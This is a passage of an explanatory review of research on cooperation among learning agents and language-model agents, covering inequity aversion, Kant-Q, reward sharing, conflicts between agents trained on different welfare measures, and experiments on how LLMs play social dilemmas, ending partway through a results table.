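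In one experiment, ten agents harvested apples and could zap each other out of the game temporarily. Five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, which left the apples to the high earners. The other existing method, social value orientation, rewards an agent for keeping a chosen balance between its own rewards and the others'. When the target was equality, low earners selectively zapped high earners because this narrowed the gap. The modified methods removed these differences in behaviour and led to higher returns.

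In another experiment, a low earner and a high earner collected coins of two colours, one colour belonging to each. The high earner lost 3 when the low earner took a coin of its colour, and the low earner lost 1 when the high earner took one of its colour. Selfish learners took every coin and averaged a return of about zero. With modified inequity aversion, both learned to collect only their own coins, and earned more.

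These gains don't bring equal payoffs. If all ten harvesters collect the same number of apples, the five high earners get three quarters of the total reward. This counts as fair under the modified rule, but not under a measure of equality based on actual payoffs. Rescaling avoids the problem of arbitrary units, because multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change its rescaled score. But the score depends on what the agent has experienced so far, so an agent that has never earned much can appear to be doing well only because its best result is low.

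All these methods need some information about other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* replaces it with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the same predictions to what it sees happen to others to judge how well they are doing. In Clean Up, agents that used these estimates with inequity aversion produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got over twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where apples again stop growing back if agents pick too many, access to true rewards gave the highest total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

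### Kant-Q and the best common action

Another approach leaves each agent's reward unchanged but limits which experiences it learns from. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) studies symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and the same payoffs from them. Its goal is what the economist John Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, in which each player takes the action it would want everyone to take.

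A Kant-Q agent keeps one estimate for each action in each situation. After every round, it observes its own reward and whether all the agents chose the same action. It makes an ordinary Q-learning update if they did and ignores the round otherwise. The estimate for an action therefore measures how much the agent gets when everyone takes that action. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, if all agents keep trying every action together, their estimates converge to the same values and identify the best common policy.

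In these matched rounds, all agents have the same expected payoff, so the sum, the product and the minimum rank the common actions in the same way, as long as payoffs are positive. The choice of welfare measure matters only for outcomes where agents act differently, and Kant-Q never considers these. Kimbrough and Lu's version of Chicken with d = 1.5 shows what it can miss:

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
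| C | 2, 2 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| D | 3.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Kant-Q compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 0 for mutual defection, so both agents cooperate, for a total of 4. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in a class of games that includes this one, no other outcome without randomisation makes a player better off without making another worse off. Here, if only one agent cooperated, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5, but the total would rise to 5. Taking turns to cooperate would give each agent an average of 2.5, but Kant-Q can't learn this because its policy always prescribes the same action to both agents.

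*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Two players get 10 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose different actions, one gets 100 and the other 200. The best common action therefore leaves both players far worse off than choosing different actions would. If the players randomised independently, using the same probabilities, they would average at most about 79 each. If a shared coin toss assigned them opposite actions, they would average 150 each.

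Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Kant-Q on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while selfish Q-learners learned to always defect. Q-learners trained on the average of the two payoffs also cooperated. Friend-Q assumes that the other player will help it get its best outcome. It learned to defect, because its best outcome is to defect while the other player cooperates.

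A second experiment simulated a fishery. The lake starts with 20 tons of fish per agent, and each month the agents choose how much to catch. Whatever remains doubles, up to the original stock, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The results cover one year:

| Agents | Learner | Months the lake lasted | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, exploring together | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
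| 5 | Kant-Q, exploring separately | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Selfish Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Average reward, 50% exploration | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | Average reward, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, exploring together | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, exploring separately | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 200 | Selfish Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 200 | Average reward, 50% exploration | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
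| 200 | Average reward, 10% exploration | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |

The best group trained on the average reward caught nearly as much as Kant-Q but divided the catch less equally. Their reward depended only on the total catch, so a more equal split would not have raised it.

Kant-Q's success in the fishery depended on the agents exploring together. They shared a random seed set before training, so they all tried the same random action each month. When five agents explored separately, the chance that all of them tried an action that none currently preferred was about one in a million, so they rarely learned anything about it.

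Exploring together also removes the difference between Kant-Q and selfish Q-learning during training. If the agents' actions always match, Kant-Q never ignores a round, and a selfish Q-learner with the same settings would make the same updates. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the common seed only to Kant-Q, so the fishery results are evidence for exploring together, not for ignoring unmatched rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma results support Kant-Q itself better, because its agents explored separately there.

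Kant-Q also has no defence against other kinds of learner. If its partner always defects, a Kant-Q agent never updates its estimate for cooperating and may keep cooperating because that estimate started high.

### How much reward agents must share

Training on the total gives an agent's own reward no more weight than anyone else's. Willis and colleagues ask how much extra weight it can have before cooperation fails. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

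new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

Agents are selfish when s = 1, and when s = 1/n they all receive the average reward, which is equivalent to training on the total. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent does better by cooperating, whatever the others do.

If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating gives the higher reward in both cases when s is below 0.75, so each player has to give away only slightly more than a quarter of its reward.

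In more complex games, researchers have to estimate the level by training agents. Willis and colleagues used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. They first trained agents without sharing, adding them to the game one at a time. They then lowered s in steps and looked for the largest value at which the total was not statistically worse than the best they had measured:

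| Environment | Agents | Self-interest level | s when training on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None | 0.20 |

At s = 0.29, an agent still weights an apple of its own about 2.5 times as heavily as one collected by another agent. In Commons Harvest, the average total rose sharply, from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, it rose only from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25, and with five runs at each value, that boundary is less certain.

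The estimates also depend on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had trained only on their own, and so had not learned to behave selfishly in a group, came to cooperate at slightly higher values of s. Willis and colleagues recommend the lower estimate because selfish incentives may still trap agents at those higher values. In both games, agents achieved the best totals when they trained at the self-interest level rather than on the total itself. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn which of its actions are useful.

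In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the agent that eats them and mushrooms that benefit the group. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. When Willis and colleagues mixed agents that had learned more and less cooperative behaviour, the total was highest with one defector, so the game doesn't meet their definition of a social dilemma. A matrix game can fail to meet it for the same reason. With R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, a player facing a cooperator prefers to cooperate only if s, the share of its own reward it keeps, is below 0.4, but s can't go below 0.5 with two players. Defection is therefore the better reply even with complete sharing, because the total is 8 when one player cooperates and 6 when both do.

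Sharing rewards can also change who does the work. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and collected no apples. If the agents actually exchange rewards at s = 0.25 and the other six harvest equally, the cleaner gets about 86% as much as each harvester. If they share rewards only in the training signal, the cleaner's actual payoff is zero.

### Missing the maximum of a shared objective

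Garrido-Merchán points out that "optimal" has an unambiguous meaning only when all agents receive the same reward. But even if the agents agree on what is best, each can change only its own behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, three possible shared rewards all rank mutual cooperation first:

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 9 | 3 |
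| One cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If both players are defecting and one switches to cooperating, the sum of their payoffs rises from 2 to 4, but the product and the minimum fall from 1 to 0. Learners trained on the product or the minimum can therefore remain stuck in mutual defection, even though both would get a higher reward if they switched together. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 100 would not help, because a player that switched alone would still lower the shared reward. There is therefore no limit to how much reward the players can miss out on.

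Training on the sum causes a different problem in the Chicken game above. The pair's reward is 4 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 0 if neither does. When both are cooperating, either can raise the reward to 5 by defecting, but if both switch at the same time, it falls to 0. They need some way to decide who should defect, and being alike doesn't provide one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* finds that knowing they are alike helps identical language models only in games where their actions should match.

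Agents that need to match actions can also miscoordinate when several common actions are equally good. Istrate measures the potential loss by comparing the payoff from perfect coordination with the payoff when agents choose separately among the best actions. With k players and r such actions, perfect coordination can yield up to r^(k − 1) times the payoff of separate choices. For example, three players choosing at random among four actions all match once in 16 rounds on average, and may get almost nothing in the others. Kant-Q has the same weakness, because agents that estimate two actions to be equally good may never settle on the same one.

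In Commons Harvest, seven agents effectively trained on the total together collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues note that all seven would have received a higher reward if one had followed the single agent's learned policy while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

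## What happens when agents are trained on different measures of welfare?

When agents share one reward, the same outcome is best for all of them, even if they fail to find it. But two companies that build negotiating agents separately may train them on different measures of welfare. Each measure could be sensible, and the agents might not interact until they have to reach a deal.

### Why the standard games hide the problem

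Mutual cooperation can rank first by the sum, the product and the minimum of the payoffs, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. When it does, agents trained on these different measures have the same target.

A symmetric conflict is also fairly easy to settle. In Bach or Stravinsky, a version of Battle of the Sexes, two people choose between two concerts. Suppose the payoffs are (3, 2) if they meet at one concert, (2, 3) if they meet at the other, and zero for both if they miss each other. Tossing a shared coin to pick the concert then gives each player 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that this solution can be acceptable under all impartial measures, which ignore who gets which payoff.

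The measures come apart when the concerts pay (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the game repeats, the players can also alternate:

| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Alternating | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |

Player 1 does best if both agents follow the sum and worst if both follow the minimum, and the reverse holds for player 2. Each player therefore has a selfish reason to favour one measure, and its partner can't easily tell whether it chose that measure on principle or out of self-interest.

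Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when separately trained agents follow incompatible measures. Not every demand can be justified by a reasonable impartial measure. If the concerts paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 would prefer the second, but it would not rank higher on any such measure. Swapping the players' payoffs doesn't change an outcome's rank on an impartial measure, and swapping them in the second outcome gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10).

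### How good faith can look like defection

An agent that only pursues welfare is easy to exploit. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, tried to prevent this with an algorithm called learning tit-for-tat. An agent using it learns a cooperative policy, which maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy, which minimises its partner's reward. In their experiments, the welfare function was the sum of the agents' rewards.

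The agent sees its partner's actions but not the policy behind them, so it keeps two models of the partner. In the cooperative model, the partner learns to maximise the same welfare function as the agent, and in the same way, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The flexible model fits whatever the partner does. At the end of each episode, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the partner's recent actions. If the flexible model did clearly better, the agent punishes its partner for one episode.

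Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on a game where players can take each other's coins. Pairs of agents using it reached the highest sum of payoffs, and agents built to exploit the algorithm's test for defection eventually cooperated too. But that test treats any partner that doesn't maximise the sum as a defector. Clifton and Riché say little about which welfare function designers should choose, and they didn't test pairs of agents with different welfare functions.

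The algorithm's rules show what could go wrong. Suppose that, in the concert game, player 1's agent follows the sum and player 2's agent follows the product:

1. Player 1's agent learns to choose Bach every time, and player 2's agent learns to alternate.
2. Their choices match only when it is Bach's turn, so they average 2 and 0.5.
3. Player 1's agent finds that its partner chose Stravinsky half the time, which a partner maximising the sum would rarely do. The flexible model fits better, so the agent registers a defection. Player 2's agent also registers one, because its partner kept choosing Bach when it was Stravinsky's turn.
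4. When one of them punishes, it chooses the concert that its partner won't choose. The matches stop, and both players get nothing.
5. The punishment ends after one episode, the agents return to their cooperative policies, and the same evidence builds up again.

Neither agent has tried to exploit the other. Even before any punishment, their payoffs of 2 and 0.5 have a lower sum, product and minimum than the payoffs from any of the three patterns in the table.

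### What happened in the experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an older method related to learning tit-for-tat. An amTFT agent learns its policies before play begins and punishes its partner once the partner's total gain from departing from the cooperative policy grows too large. They trained some agents on the sum of payoffs and others on an inequality-averse measure, which subtracts a penalty for gaps between the players' recent rewards.

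The plainest figures come from Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues' *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021. It reports average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game for pairs of agents from separate training runs:

| What the agents maximised | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both the inequality-averse measure | 2.00 | 2.00 |
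| One the sum, the other the inequality-averse measure | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two agents that faithfully followed defensible measures of welfare got the worst possible result by both measures. Players choosing at random would have done better, averaging 1.5 and 0.75.

The agents failed because they kept going to different concerts, not because they punished each other. In this game, a player that misses its partner gains nothing, so amTFT doesn't count this as a defection.

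The draft also tested LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that maximises only a player's own payoff. Agents trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but agents from separate runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. Most training runs settled on one of the three patterns in the earlier table, and agents from different runs had often learned incompatible behaviour. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated.

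Each of those three patterns maximises some measure of welfare, although no LOLA agent had a welfare objective. A pair reaching the outcome with the highest sum, product or minimum of payoffs is therefore weak evidence that the agents were pursuing that measure.

Agents did mistake good faith for defection in a second game, an asymmetric version of the coin game. Players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one player benefits more from it than the other. Each player can also collect Disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help. The sum of payoffs is highest if the players always collect Cooperation coins, but under the inequality-averse measure, the player who benefits less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin. The amTFT agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

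Stastny and colleagues scored each pair by whichever of the two measures rated it more highly, with 0 for complete failure and 1 for the best possible result:

| One player accepts | Other accepts the sum | Other accepts the inequality-averse measure | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequality-averse measure | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

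Training agents on different measures does not always lead to conflict, and the result can depend on which player follows which measure. The disagreement led to the score of 0.12, which is poor by either measure, in only one of the two possible arrangements. When the players swapped measures, pairs scored 0.92. A likely explanation is that, after the swap, the player who benefits less follows the sum and leaves the Disagreement coins alone, so its partner has nothing to punish.

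### The cost of accepting several measures

The agents that accept both measures use the remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose. Such an agent starts with one measure from its list. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare measure, the agent picks from its list again instead of punishing, but it still punishes behaviour it classifies as defection. Making one player flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.69.

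Flexibility has a cost in bargaining power, because a flexible agent ends up following the measure of a partner that accepts only one. In the concert game, suppose that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. Ignoring the rounds it takes to settle, the designers' choices give these payoffs:

| | Player 2 accepts only the inequality-averse measure | Player 2 accepts both |
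|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player's payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, where being flexible corresponds to cooperating. A designer who expects a flexible partner does better by insisting on one measure, but if both designers insist, they get nothing.

Better algorithms can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose that always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky are both equilibria, and each player insists on its favourite. Player 1 can't get more than 2, because otherwise choosing Stravinsky would not be its best reply to player 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than 1. Two flexible agents can average 3 and 1.5, but only by following policies that others can exploit.

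### Later proposals

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a way to avoid the worst failures without losing bargaining power. Players submit programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' default choices would clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they move to an outcome in both sets.

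Under the paper's assumptions, each player ends up with at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the concert game, this guarantees 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, which is the limit for two players who each insist on a favourite. A player can safely accept outcomes that bring its partner up to this level, because doing so doesn't reward the partner for holding out. The guarantee requires programs that can read each other perfectly and players who believe that willingness to renegotiate won't be punished. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the players may fail to get anything better.

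Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests a different compromise, in which an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if its partner also does worse than under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose that both agents get 8 if they fail to agree, one agent considers (12, 12) fair, and its partner considers (11, 13) fair. The agent could accept (10, 11). Both then do better than with no deal, but the partner gets 11 instead of 12, so it wouldn't benefit from exaggerating what it considers fair. Even when the disagreement is honest, both agents get less than they would under either (12, 12) or (11, 13).

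Incompatible conventions can cause similar failures among self-interested agents. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) prove that a group of no-regret learners that cooperate well with each other will not necessarily cooperate with an outsider. Members might open with a series of moves that serves as a secret handshake, and play cautiously when a partner gets it wrong. However, an outsider that has watched the group can imitate a member just long enough to find a good joint pattern, then commit to a strategy that gives its partner a reason to keep to that pattern or move to something better.

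Some later tests of learning algorithms avoid the hardest part of the problem. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) modifies a negotiation game so that every negotiation yields some reward. If both players claim all of an item, each gets half the reward for an uncontested claim, so there is no deadlock. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to probe their partners and steer adaptable ones towards better conventions, but tests them only where the players' interests agree. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) does include repeated Bach or Stravinsky with stubborn partners, which tests whether an agent can recognise when to give way.

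### Which measures survive a change of units

Designers could avoid the conflict by agreeing on one measure, but if they chose the sum, they would also need to agree on the units for each player's payoffs. In the earlier calculation for this game, recording player 2's payoffs in units a third the size tripled those figures and gave Stravinsky the higher sum. If one company uses those units and the other uses the original ones, both agents follow the sum, but one always chooses Stravinsky and the other always chooses Bach, so they never meet.

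The best pattern of play under each measure changes as follows:

| Measure | Original units | Player 2's figures tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Always Bach | Always Stravinsky |
| Minimum | Always Stravinsky | Bach in 80% of rounds |
| Product | Bach in half the rounds | Bach in half the rounds |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Bach in half the rounds | Bach in half the rounds |

Tripling one player's payoffs triples every product, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs also leaves the order unchanged if the product uses gains over the payoff from failing to agree, because the constant cancels. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives all players the same share of their largest possible gain. Here player 1 gets 3 out of a possible 4 and player 2 gets 1.5 out of a possible 2, so each gets 75% whatever the units.

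These two measures also have drawbacks. Suppose players can mix outcomes worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), and get nothing if they disagree. Maximising the product selects (75, 75). If a new option worth (100, 70) appears, it selects that instead, so player 2 gets 5 less because an option was added. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then give each player about 77, but it depends on the most each player could get, so an outcome that nobody would choose can affect the result. The sum, by contrast, can favour a deal that leaves one player worse off than no deal, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes.

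Choosing units for utility is particularly difficult with artificial agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) observes that an artificial agent's utility may not correspond to anyone's wellbeing. It discusses scaling each agent's utility to match that of the person it acts for, but adding the results still requires a way to compare those people. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against putting utilities on a standard scale and adding them up. It suggests that separate parties might naturally converge on the product of their gains instead.

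Economists have found some support for the product by treating the choice of measure as a game. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002), players can choose any bargaining solution as their strategy, and the game's results support the product. The game extends a mechanism by van Damme, which Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed could produce inefficient outcomes when players chose different solutions. Separately trained agents would first have to agree to use such a mechanism.

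## Do language-model agents respond to welfare, to payoffs or to the description of the game?

The learners in the earlier experiments learned about a game mainly from the rewards they received. A language model already has habits from its training when the game starts. Its developers first train it to predict a large amount of text, including discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and many stories about sharing and cheating, and then adjust its behaviour using human feedback. In most experiments it doesn't learn from rewards during the game. A prompt describes the rules and payoffs in words and lists the earlier moves, and the model replies with an action.

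The earlier arguments about what can affect a learning update therefore don't apply to such an agent. The prompt usually states the other player's payoffs too, so the agent could add them to its own and aim for the highest total. It could also choose the action that is best for itself. Or it could do what people usually do in similar stories, such as paying a fair share, and largely ignore the numbers. All three can lead to cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so we can't tell from a high cooperation rate there which one the agent is doing.

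### Changing only the size of the penalties

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. The English prompt tells each copy to minimise its own total penalty:

| Penalties | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
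| Defect | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games with five models in five languages, and told each copy of a model that it was either cooperative or selfish.

As in the earlier theory, multiplying payoffs by a positive number doesn't change anyone's incentives, so an agent that cared only about its own penalty should play the same way at every scale. The prompt also announces that there will be ten rounds, and a selfish player who reasoned backwards from the last one would always defect. An agent that minimised the pair's total penalty should not change its play either, because mutual cooperation has the lowest total at every scale. Yet cooperation changed in all five models:

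| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. These opposite changes partly cancel out in the five-model average, which varies by only 15 points.

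Surprisingly, at the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, every model cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish. Gemini cooperated 46 points more at those scales but 22 points less at larger ones. Qwen cooperated much more at every scale when called selfish.

An agent concerned with the total or with its own penalty would not behave like this. Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Numbers like 0.02 are rarer in text than numbers like 2, and models split them into tokens differently. The crime story and the description of the player's character stay the same when the penalties change, so their influence relative to the penalties may shift. Companies also train their models differently after the initial stage, and the models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to higher stakes. The experiment can't separate these causes. The Arabic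 and Chinese prompts were also confusing, because they listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. That can't be the main cause of the scale effect, because four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

The pair's welfare, measured by its total penalty, had a correlation of 0.985 with joint cooperation. Han and colleagues report this as a check that they had recorded the payoffs correctly, but it also means we can't tell from their data whether a cooperating model was following the total or had a habit of cooperating. Multiplying only one player's penalties by 5 would help to distinguish these explanations. The total penalty would then be 12 if both cooperated and 10 if that player alone defected, while each player's incentives would stay the same.

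### When contributing makes the group poorer

A game with several of the same models does separate cooperation from the highest total. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out all the savings with a probability that the prompt stated. The best choice for the group depends on this risk:

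| Risk of catastrophe | Expected total if nobody contributes | Total if the group contributes exactly 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 120 |
| 10% | 216 | 120 |
| 50% | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 24 | 120 |

When the risk is below 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes, and no player can gain by being the only one to contribute. Above 50%, the group does best by contributing exactly enough to reach the target, for example if each player contributes a fair share of 20. Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed when there was no risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target half the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%.

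At a risk of 10%, a very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid losing everything. At zero risk, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. A familiar rule could explain it, since dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds gives exactly 2, one of the three amounts on offer.

The original prompt encouraged this reading. It called the pool a "climate account", told the group that it "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions. Huynh and colleagues also tried neutral wording, and then added a sentence telling the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions per player were:

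| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff stated as goal | 10% risk, same goal | 90% risk, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

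Stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk, so these models could use the payoffs when the prompt told them what to aim for. But at 10% risk they returned to the fair share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%. That change could reflect concern for its own payoff or for the group's total, because at 90% risk contributing the fair share is best for the group and also best for each player if the others contribute theirs. Huynh and colleagues did not test a prompt that made the group's total the goal, so it is unclear whether the models responded to the selfish content of the new sentence or just to having a clear goal.

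When asked separately whether paying the fair share or paying nothing gave the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk but their contributions hardly changed, so poor arithmetic does not fully explain the contributions either.

In another version, each model played with five partners that followed fixed rules. Out of 1,000 such games, the model maximized its own payoff in only 186, and in all of those the best strategy happened to be contributing the fair share. When the partners always contributed 4, they reached the target by themselves in round six. After the target was reached, Grok contributed another 16 units on average and Qwen another 8, while the other three models contributed almost nothing. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may come from mistakes in adding up the contributions.

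### Adding a moral story

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) changed the description of the game instead. They used a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions. In the first, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In the second, rival AI companies can violate their users' privacy to gain customers. In the third, rival manufacturers can save money by making a cleaning product that harms the environment.

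Nine models played against partners that either always cooperated or always defected. The prompts did not give them an explicit goal. The figures below combine how often a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the share of its money that it contributed in the public goods game:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
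| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions and earned less as a result. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their cooperation rates in the neutral versions were low, so the fixed pattern of contributing one's share in the collective-risk game doesn't extend to every game or every model.

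The models may not have been responding only to the story, because a moral description also contains information about people outside the game. Suppose that 100 new users choose between the two AI companies each month. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. When the rival respects privacy, a violation therefore moves 25 users between the companies but leaves their total at 100. An agent that followed the companies' summed payoffs would be indifferent, but one that also counted the harm to users would have a reason to respect their privacy.

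The differences between the three stories don't fit that explanation well. Most models behaved most morally in the contract story, where a dishonest report harms only the other player, and least morally in the privacy story, where the victims are outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since they are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. The contract story also involves an explicit promise, and keeping promises is a familiar rule. A better test of concern for outsiders would keep the story the same and vary how many people the action harms.

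The models' own payoffs mattered too. All nine cooperated less when a payoff below a certain level could end the game early. They also cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly because only the public goods game allows partial contributions. Rewording the prompts without changing their moral content shifted the moral score by an average of only 1.8 points in the two models tested.

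*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) more directly separates an agent's own interest from total utility. It classifies each move by whether it raises, lowers or doesn't change the agent's own utility, and does the same for the utility of the whole system. A move counts as a sacrifice if it lowers the agent's utility and raises the system's. The models fell into two types, one more selfish and one more altruistic, and this division was stable across prompts. Unlike a cooperation rate alone, this method can show that a model acts against its own interest for the group's benefit, but it doesn't rule out that the altruistic models were following a familiar role.

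### Changing the incentives but not the totals

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

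When the models played each game just once, all the recent ones defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but can see their new partner's recent history. In one version, they can also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
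- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator act for them. A mediator might cooperate if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments between themselves that depend on what each of them does.

For the last two, the models themselves proposed the mediators or contracts and voted on them. The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

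| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | – |
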